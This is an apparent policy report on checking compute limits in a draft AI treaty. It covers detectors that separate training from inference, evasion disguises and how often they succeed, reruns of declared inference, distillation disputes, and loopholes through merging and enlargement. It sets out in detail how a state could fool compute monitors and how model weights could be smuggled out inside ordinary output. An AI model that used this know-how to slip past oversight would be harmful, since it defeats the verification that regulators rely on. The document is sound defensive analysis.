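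The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It examines the signals in 30-second stretches for patterns such as how regularly the power rises and falls. On runs it hadn't seen, it labelled 98.2 percent of stretches correctly, missing 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1 percent of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it labelled more than 99 percent of undisguised work correctly.

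These overall figures include ordinary training that nobody tried to hide. To test the detector against deliberate evasion, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds designing new disguises and then retraining the detector on them. They also tested each disguise against a detector trained on all the others but not on that one, which is the closest match to an evader using a new disguise.

| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by the previous detector | Caught by a detector trained only on other disguises |
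|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

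Once the detector had been trained on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. This is weak evidence that it would work for a treaty, because a verifier could rarely train it on a state's secret disguise. Against disguises it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent with round five included. Accuracy was below 90 percent for five of the twenty families of disguise.

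In round five, the evader could examine the internals of the previous detector, and its best disguise escaped 94 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. Between rival states, though, the evader would normally have this access. No government would let a rival use secret software to monitor its chips, and the guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues describe have an openly published design. The 43 to 87 percent in the last row is therefore the most relevant range for a treaty.

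The 43 percent comes from a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning by the same kind of opponent was easier to catch, at 87 percent. The detector did worst on small modifications, which matter more for the draft's limit on changing old models than for its limit on new ones.

The detector did best on multi-chip jobs, and a run near 10^24 FLOP would need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the better performance to the traffic between chips. None of the nine signals measures the fast direct links that carry this traffic, so the detector must be picking it up through side effects, such as changes in power and activity. None of the four multi-chip disguises used DiLoCo-style training, which removes most of the traffic, so it isn't clear how well the detector would do against such training.

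### What the experiment leaves open

The largest machines in the tests had eight chips, and the most powerful of them was barely large enough to require registration under the draft treaty. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights. They built their disguises in PyTorch, a standard software framework, without writing custom code for the chip's basic operations. They didn't test chips from Huawei, AMD or Google, or inference that serves many users at once, which is much of what a commercial data centre does. They also didn't test an evader with the resources of a state, which could buy the same chips, copy the published detector and practise against it for years.

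Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that using measurements such as power to tell training from inference would be "likely difficult" against a state. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari's results for small clusters are more encouraging. Reinforcement learning would be harder to label because it alternates between training and inference.

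All the results also assume that the readings are genuine. For a company renting chips this is a fair assumption, because the cloud provider controls the machine and collects the readings. A state that owns the machine could forge them, so Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using the detector against an owner:

- The monitor must read the signals along a path that the owner can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from replaying old recordings of harmless work.
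- The computer running the monitor must check at start-up that nobody has replaced the software (secure boot), since a modified detector could label everything as inference.

A power meter outside the chip would help detect some disguises. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 jobs on a desktop computer connected to a household smart plug. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the plug measured 68 to 80 watts more than the graphics chip's own readings. With some of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy, and the chip's readings didn't include that processor's power use.

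### Questions for an untrusted machine

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, that the owner may have altered both the chip and the computer around it. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the answers instead of reading the chip's signals, because a chip busy with something else answers late.

One type of puzzle uses matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that AI models mostly perform. An otherwise idle H100 solved one in 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 seconds while running a model with 7 billion weights and 4.7 seconds while running one with 72 billion. Another test fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requires a calculation that uses all of it. If the owner has moved the data out to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more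 than a third of a second late, which is easy to measure even over a network. The memory test barely slows other work, but it occupies most of the chip's memory. The other puzzles use less memory but draw a lot of power and slow down legitimate jobs.

Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside their puzzles, so their results show whether a chip is busy but not whether it is training. They set no thresholds for late answers and give no error rates. Their design also accepts an answer from a different chip of the same model, which a state with many chips could exploit. The method seems most useful for confirming that a chip declared idle is idle.

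### Rerunning a sample of declared inference

A verifier could also ask the state to declare which inference its chips performed, and check the claim by repeating some of it. Inference suits this better than training does, because each request is short and separate from the others. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a version for rivals who don't trust each other's chips:

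1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They compute digital fingerprints of all the traffic and send only the fingerprints to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, with a record of what each part was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
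4. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the declared computation and compare the results.
5. If the computers agree, the facility releases a short verdict and nothing else.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes the taps in detail. They include a gateway that removes messages hidden in the traffic's timing or addressing information, to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the tapped cables.

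Under this system, a state that claimed its chips were doing inference would have to produce the declared model's real answers, which it could get only by running the model. Checking the answers takes much less compute, because the verifier already has the finished text and can have the model read it in one pass. At the speeds in *DiFR*, checking 1 percent of the answers would take at most about a third of a percent of the original chip time.

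A checker can't expect an exact match, since the same model and prompt can give slightly different numbers depending on the hardware and on which requests the chip handles together. *DiFR* gives two ways to allow for this. The checker can use the same random seed as the original run and compare the tokens it gets with the recorded ones, or it can compare compressed copies of the model's internal calculations.

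*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tests the first method against someone smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers. For a 30-billion-weight model, the smuggler could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, while the checker wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of honest output. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The same limit would help against hidden training, because groups of chips exchanging updates disguised as answers would have to fit them into that half percent.

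Random sampling can catch even a small amount of cheating. If 1 percent of a state's declared answers were false, 500 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because a state that wants to remain in the treaty can't risk being caught even once.

But a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because it could also come from a faulty chip, a software error or a mistake in the records, and a state could learn to blame malfunctions. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves that procedure for others to work out. Nobody has built the full system, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip checks until there is much more research.

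### A little training in a lot of inference

Rerunning a sample of the declared inference can confirm that it was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. A state could serve real users with most of its chip time and train with the rest.

Seferis and Fist argue that masking can only add activity to a job. That helps detect a customer whose only large job is the one it is hiding, but a state with a national inference service exceeds their thresholds every day for legitimate reasons, so a flag wouldn't help find the training. The state also wouldn't have to pay for fake activity, since it would be running the inference anyway. Diluting the training this way does make it take longer.

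How much longer a training run takes when hidden in inference depends on the compute limit. Suppose a state runs inference on 10,000 H100s and gives 5 percent of their time to training, the equivalent of 500 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the hidden run reaches 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, or about a month and a half if interruptions waste half the work. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years. Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of dilution "unviable at frontier scale". That is plausible for the larger run, but a state could easily afford the smaller one.

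Rahman and Tajdari tested mixtures with up to twenty parts inference to one part training, which is close to this example. A detector that hadn't trained on this class of disguise still caught it 87 percent of the time on average. A 23-day run would give the detector more than 60,000 stretches to classify on each chip. If its misses were random, the flags would soon far outnumber the usual false alarms, even at a detection rate of 43 percent. But if it consistently misclassified a particular disguise, watching for longer wouldn't help.

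Network taps make dilution harder because they divide the chips into groups. Cankaya suggests that a group used for inference could be as small as a few hundred chips. To train across several groups, the state would have to send updates through the taps. If it trained inside one group of 250 H100s, using a fifth of their time, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 234 days. The state would then have to get the weights out past the taps, or run the new model inside the group and send out answers that the declared model wouldn't have given.

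The verifier would need to account for the chips' time. It would know from the taps how many tokens each group had processed, and from the reruns roughly how long that should take. Any remaining time would be an upper limit on hidden training. Some time would always be left over, because demand falls at night and the speed of inference depends on how many requests a chip handles together. An operator could report slow, inefficient service while working faster and using the saved time for training.

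Memory tests like those of Monfared and colleagues could account for the idle hours by keeping the memory of unused chips full of random data. If too much time remained unexplained, inspectors could have the chips switched off, as the draft treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable for any monitored facility, but it would cut off people who depend on the inference service.

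A state needs the equivalent of about 32 H100s running continuously to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the verifier could check the 10,000 chips only as one pool, it would have to explain all but 0.3 percent of their time to rule that out. If the chips were divided into tapped groups of 250, it could leave almost 13 percent of each group's time unexplained. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models would reduce that margin to about 1 percent.

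## What becomes of the rule when inference does part of the work of training?

Checks on declared inference treat inference and training as separate jobs. A state could pass every check with genuine inference and then use the results to improve a model. Developers already do this routinely, mostly through reinforcement learning, which they use after pre-training to teach a model to reason. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the process as a loop:

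1. The developer gives the current model a batch of problems, and the model writes several attempts at each.
2. A grader scores every attempt. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a short program that checks the answer. For other tasks it is often another model.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt with the average score for the same problem.
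4. The new version of the model writes the next batch.

Only the third step changes the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, and so is grading them with a model. Developers generate the attempts with the same software that serves customers, and they have to keep generating new ones because the model has changed since it wrote the old ones.

### How much of the work is inference?

Inference often takes up most of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues found that generating answers took 49 percent of each training step, or 58 percent when the answers were longer, and they cite other measurements of 70 to over 90 percent. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a project that continued training existing models. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined.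 In the more compute-intensive of the two reinforcement learning stages, generating answers took 81 to 87 percent of each step.

Writing takes a smaller share when measured in FLOP, the unit that compute rules use. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that writing speed depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, so a long writing phase may involve little arithmetic. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so writing accounts for about a quarter of the operations if a developer trains once on every attempt. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, estimated a similar split for small models. In their best runs with rule-based grading, weight updates took about 72 percent of the FLOP and writing took nearly all the rest. When a second model did the grading, updates took about 44 percent.

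Inference takes a larger share if the developer discards most attempts or relies on a big model that isn't being trained. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), an extreme case, trains a small model to suggest ideas to a large one whose weights stay fixed. To score those suggestions, the large model writes 1,024 answers to each problem and a grader makes 1,024 judgements before any of the small model's weights change.

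Reinforcement learning is also taking a growing part of developers' budgets. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that the leading companies are concentrating on scaling it up. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports second-hand that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pre-training the underlying model. If that is right, a count of pre-training alone might miss most of the compute used to train a model.

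### One project, two sizes

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model with 50 billion weights. The model writes 32 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 3 million problems, and a second model of the same size reads and grades them all. Each attempt takes 10^15 FLOP to write, 10^15 to grade and 3×10^15 to train on.

The table gives the project's compute in units of 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty requires a report above 1 and bans post-training above 10.

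| | Train on every attempt | Train on the best attempt in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attempts | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Grading attempts | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Updating weights | 28.8 | 0.9 |
| **Total, counting only updates** | **28.8** | **0.9** |
| **Total, counting updates and writing** | **38.4** | **10.5** |
| **Total, counting everything** | **48.0** | **20.1** |

The first version of the project breaks the limit however the verifier counts. The second doesn't even have to be reported if only the updates count, but the treaty bans it if the attempts count too. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, but they don't say whether that covers the whole loop or only the step that changes the weights.

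A model trained only on its best attempts learns nothing from its failures and may need more rounds of training. But Gholipour and colleagues point out that a model can learn more from some attempts than from others, and they survey methods for using less compute on the uninformative ones. A developer who adopted such a method to save money would also reduce the compute counted under a rule that ignored inference.

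Generating the attempts and updating the model can also happen in different places. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could do the 0.9×10^22 FLOP of updates in under a week of running time, while registered data centres generated the attempts as lawful inference. Kryś and colleagues explain that the machines generating attempts send back only text and scores, and need only enough memory to run the model. Their example is a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run a model with 671 billion weights. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest for blocking large training runs would let this text through.

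More data travels in the other direction, because each machine needs the new weights after every update. The 50-billion-weight model is about 50 gigabytes in an 8-bit format, which takes a little over an hour to send at 100 megabits a second. A developer can send new weights less often, but the attempts then come from an older version of the model and are less reliable for training the new one.

### Synthetic data

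Synthetic data separates inference from training more completely, because a fixed model writes the training text in advance, perhaps months earlier and in another country. If the two models are the same size, writing takes more arithmetic than training when the developer keeps less than a third of the text. If the writing model is ten times larger, writing takes more than three times as much arithmetic as training even if the developer keeps all the text.

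Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much compute developers spend on generating synthetic data, so it is hard to say how much the American laws miss by leaving it out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest includes synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu don't separate. They also measured money, which is a rough guide to FLOP because experiments use chips less efficiently.

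### Models that keep learning after release

A company can also train on the work its model does for customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its current coding model and turns the users' reactions into scores. It then updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits about 2 percent more often after such training.

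Here the attempts require no extra compute, since customers had asked for them anyway. It also becomes hard to define what counts as one run. Suppose the 50-billion-weight model trains on a billion tokens of user sessions every five hours. Each update takes 3×10^20 FLOP, far below the draft's reporting threshold. The total across successive versions of the model passes that threshold after a week and reaches the 10^23 ban after ten weeks. A treaty that added up the updates would force the company to stop improving the model at that point, while one that counted each update separately would never limit the service.

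### Spending compute at use instead

The inference described so far all contributes to training a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use more compute on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it write many answers and choosing the best.

This weakens an argument for compute limits that Heim made in *Training Compute Thresholds* (April 2024). Heim wrote that one advantage of such limits is that they are hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable model. In early 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual could make up for about 100 times less training. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

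Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a 2023 analysis, done before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. A more recent analysis by Epoch AI finds that when more inference can solve a task, it is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But more reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved. Epoch AI adds that data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. No newer exchange rate has replaced the old one, and any single rate would probably be wrong for many tasks.

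Still, the old estimate gives a rough idea of who would gain. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request, though this makes more sense as a per-token figure, since such a model needs roughly that much to write one token. With 1,000 times as much inference, it would match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on suitable tasks. The extra inference would cancel out the savings in training compute after about a trillion tokens of answers. A company serving the public might reach that total quickly. A government that wanted a thousand very good answers, each 10,000 tokens long, would need only 10^21 FLOP.

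To leave a hundredfold margin for this, the draft treaty would have to lower its ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^22, the level at which it now starts requiring reports. Even that wouldn't help with older models such as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download and, under the draft, run with 1,000 times the usual inference. Scher and colleagues write that a future method that made much better use of inference could threaten the agreement with little warning, and they would restrict research on such methods.

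### Counting, capping or banning

One remedy is to count all inference that feeds training. This is easiest for reinforcement learning inside one cluster, where guarantee processors could record the writing and grading of attempts in the same log as the training updates. Text from elsewhere would arrive as unexplained data. If the chips held that data for three months, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, reinforcement learning that relied on it would stop working because the attempts would be out of date, while synthetic data would only be delayed.

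Counting such inference as training would barely affect small developers. Even if *CantoneseLLM v2* had used H100s at full speed for all 2,472 chip-hours of its automatically checked reinforcement learning, including failed attempts, the total would have been under 9×10^21 FLOP, too little to report. Users of a product like Cursor's would be worse off, because a company whose traffic counted as training would reach the limit sooner as it became more popular, and would probably stop learning from its customers. The treaty could exempt inference that customers had requested, but a state could then have its ministries request whatever the project needed. A better compromise might exempt user traffic only up to a fixed allowance per model.

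Counting the inference that feeds training does not limit the compute spent when a model is used, which would need a second cap. A cap on a country's total inference would ration AI services for everyone, including hospitals and schools that have no part in training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a narrower rule that would convert unusually heavy inference on each request into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the model's total. Under their rule, the model that used 1,000 times the normal inference would count as a 10^26 model. This would mostly affect people with hard problems, such as programmers and scientists. A state could avoid the rule by sending a thousand ordinary requests and choosing the best answer outside the system.

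Enforcing a cap on each request would also mean monitoring how people use AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern inference and found that existing commercial technology supports fifteen of them, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive than their current plan, and would turn to them if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run.

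The third possibility is to ban reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data altogether. The draft already allows this, since training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques and the parties could leave these two off the list. That would stop the first version of the project in the table, but not the second unless its attempts counted toward the 10^22 FLOP threshold. A ban would also block useful work, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models safer as well as more capable. They would have to correct their models by other means.

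## Can distillation, merging or enlargement hide the computation behind a model?

Much of a model's ability can come from computation done before its own training began. Developers can reuse this earlier computation in three main ways: distillation, merging (combining the weights of several trained models) and enlargement (adding new weights to a small trained model and then training the bigger one). A rule that covers only the newest job leaves out the earlier computation in each case.

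### How distillation works

Distillation involves an existing model, the teacher, and a new and usually smaller one, the student:

1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away the poor answers, often with a model as the judge.
4. The student trains on the rest, which makes it more likely to answer as the teacher did.

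A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token the teacher chose. A paying customer normally sees only the teacher's answers.

Distillation takes little compute because the compute-heavy search is already done. In reinforcement learning, a model may write dozens of attempts to find one worth learning from, whereas a student model trains on the good ones from the start. The teacher's text also focuses on the skill the developer wants, unlike text from the open web.

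In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning several small models on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-weight model, without examples from R1, and that model scored only 47 percent.

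If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them three times, its training took about 2.3×10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Counting the inference that feeds training, as the previous section considered, would add only roughly 3×10^20 FLOP, since R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights on each token. That figure excludes any examples DeepSeek discarded.

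However, most of the computation behind the student came before DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The student began as one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had pre-trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than the draft would allow for any new model and more than a thousand times what DeepSeek's fine-tuning took.

### How much compute does it save?

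At the start of 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation cuts compute by up to about ten times. They based this largely on the relative sizes of students and teachers. For example, they cite an estimate that Orca, a 13-billion-weight student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a student ten times smaller than its teacher is usually also somewhat worse, so this method overstates the saving for equal ability. When they compared students with ordinary models that perform equally well, the best students needed 60 percent less compute, a saving of two and a half times.

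Their other evidence comes from reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where new agents learned from older ones. In one experiment, the new agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it finished 42 percent ahead. In another, reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 if the aim was to match it, but only by a factor of two to five if the aim was to beat it.

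*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), compares distillation with ordinary training when the developer's compute must also cover the teacher. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute. But a developer who wants a single student and has no teacher yet should use all the available compute to train that one model normally. A state in that position gains from distillation only if the verifier doesn't count the teacher's compute.

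Students also have limits. DeepSeek's smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 29 percent on the mathematics test. Even the 32-billion-weight student was nine points behind R1 on graduate-level science questions. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but closed little of the gap on tasks that the answers didn't cover well. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which a student gained dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even though the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

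### Four kinds of teacher

Whether a verdict on the student can reveal the teacher depends on where the teacher came from.

A state might use **its own earlier model**, trained on registered chips after the treaty began. This case is the easiest to check, because the teacher's training also needed a verdict. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the small student. That would evade a law that applies when a company puts a model on the market, but the draft treaty limits training itself, so an unreleased teacher breaks it too. The state can still train a teacher with 9×10^23 FLOP and a student with another 9×10^23, and each will pass. To count the two runs together, the text the teacher generates for the student would have to carry a certificate, like those Petrie and Aarne propose for weights. A state that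 removed the certificate would face only their waiting period for unexplained data.

Distilling from **an open model** leaves even less evidence. A government can download the model and run it in its own data centres, where the draft puts no limit on inference. The student's chips then receive a large file of text that could have come from anywhere. Inspectors might learn the text's origin from the training code and data, but the draft lets them examine these in runs above 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's student would have been well below that.

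When the teacher is **a foreign model queried through its public service**, another country's chips did all the teacher's work. Every verdict the student's government hands over is true, and compute accounting for its own data centres finds nothing missing. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that a developer who queries a closed model won't know how much compute was behind it, and suggest estimating the amount from the market price. But the price of an answer mostly reflects the cost of running the model and is a poor guide to the cost of training it. Payments can be audited, though a buyer who uses false accounts won't produce the receipts.

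The last kind is **a model older than the treaty**. The draft limits further training of such a model to 10^23 FLOP. But a student model that starts from random weights and learns from the old model's answers counts as a new model, so a state can train it with up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much. Leaving distillation off the list of approved techniques would prevent this only in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

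### The disputes of 2026

People began to argue publicly about detecting distillation in 2026, when American companies and officials accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, and matched some to particular employees. A single request could look harmless, but the campaigns stood out because thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also acknowledged that leading developers routinely distil their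 own models to make cheaper versions.

By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given exchange counts for five campaigns. The last column below shows the estimated compute needed to train a 50-billion-weight student once on every exchange, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange. The true lengths are unknown, and a developer would probably discard much of the text.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Compute to train the student |
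|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 2.3×10^23 FLOP |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 3.5×10^22 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1.8×10^22 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 5×10^21 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 6×10^20 |

On these assumptions, only the Alibaba campaign would have supplied enough text to exceed the draft's 10^23 limit on post-training. Two of the others would have required a report, and two would not. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

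Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reason to agree but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claims and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

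China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejects the accusations as lacking any actual evidence. It points to how soon the Chinese models appeared after the American ones, and says that many American companies, none of which it names, have distilled Chinese models.

NSA, CISA, and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published in September, names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Parts of the advisory are careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025,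 including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025.

The ministry replied that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-owned *Global Times*. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, starting in early July, to extract reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

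The companies' evidence came almost entirely from accounts, payments and requests on the teacher's side. It can show that someone collected answers in bulk, but it is weaker evidence that a particular model was trained on them. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic could also compare the timing with the company's public release plans. None of these statements describes a test on a finished student model that settled the question. A verifier who saw only the result of such a test would know less than Brockman did.

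Even the teacher's owner can lose track of where its answers go. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges. A government could buy text from so many intermediaries that no provider would notice a large customer. If the teacher is an open model or the government's own, there is no outside provider to notice the copying.

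A treaty could make member states' AI companies report suspicious bulk use to the verifier. That would help with only one of the four kinds of teacher. Because the reports would come from the accused state's competitors, the verifier would need to check them against the companies' own records, which contain customers' private conversations.

### Merging models

Merging leaves a different trace, because what passes from the old models to the new one is weights.

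The simplest merging method averages each weight across several models. This generally works only if the models were trained from the same earlier model and their weights haven't moved too far apart. Two models trained from different random starting points may be equally good, but their average is usually useless. Low-communication training also depends on averaging weights.

A second method adds task differences. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for two versions fine-tuned on different tasks, the merged weights are

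θ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)

Each bracket is the change made by one round of fine-tuning. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such sums can produce a single model that does several tasks well, often after the developer scales the brackets down.

The third method keeps the models whole and joins them as experts. A small component called the router decides which one or more of them handle each piece of text.

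Averaging models adds modest gains, too small for any state to build an evasion plan around. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several versions of one model, each fine-tuned with different settings. The result often beat the best single version and took no more compute to run.

Combining specialised models, called experts, could matter more. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues separately trained 64 small language models, each on a different type of text. Together the models had 22.4 billion weights and predicted text as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. Combinations of models trained on random slices of the same data did poorly, so the benefit came from specialisation.

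On this measure, the group of separate networks did better than one large model, contrary to what Petrie and colleagues expected. But each expert had only about 350 million weights, and predicting the next word is a different test from solving a problem that needs two specialities at once. The experiment doesn't show whether five experts near the draft treaty's limit would equal one model trained with five times as much compute, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that they would be much worse.

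### Largest part or sum?

Suppose a state trains a base model with 4×10^23 FLOP and makes five copies. It trains each copy on a different field with another 5×10^23 FLOP, then joins them as experts. An honest company trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, makes five copies, fine-tunes each with 0.1×10^23 FLOP and averages them. The table gives both totals in units of 10^23 FLOP, so the draft's ban begins at 10.

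| What the verifier counts | Five experts | Five averaged versions |
|---|---|---|
| The merging job alone | about 0 | about 0 |
| The largest part, with its ancestors | 9 | 9.1 |
| The five parts' totals, added together | 45 | 45.5 |
| Every operation in the lineage, once | 29 | 9.5 |

Both pass if only the largest part is counted, although the experts represent almost three times the permitted compute. Adding the five totals puts both over the limit, because it counts each base model five times. Only the last method distinguishes them, and Petrie and Aarne's log can do this if every part comes with its certificate.

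The state could, however, merge the models on an ordinary computer without a guarantee processor, so the merge would produce no verdict. Averaging five models with 100 billion weights each takes only about 5×10^11 operations. The verifier would find out only if the chips that later ran the merged model had to check its certificate, and requiring that goes beyond a rule on training. If the models are experts, the state doesn't need to merge them, because ordinary software can choose between five separate files that each have a valid certificate.

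### Enlarging a model

Enlargement makes a small trained model wider or deeper. The developer copies the trained weights into part of the new model, fills the rest with newly initialized weights or weights derived from the old ones, and continues training the whole model. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies from 2022 to 2024 and put the saving at 20 to 76 percent. The 76 percent saving was on an image model. The same method saved 39 percent on one small language model and 60 percent on another, while other methods saved 22 to 52 percent on small language models. One of the models, BERT-Base, has about 110 million weights, roughly 6,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so applying these results to a run near the draft treaty's limit is a large extrapolation.

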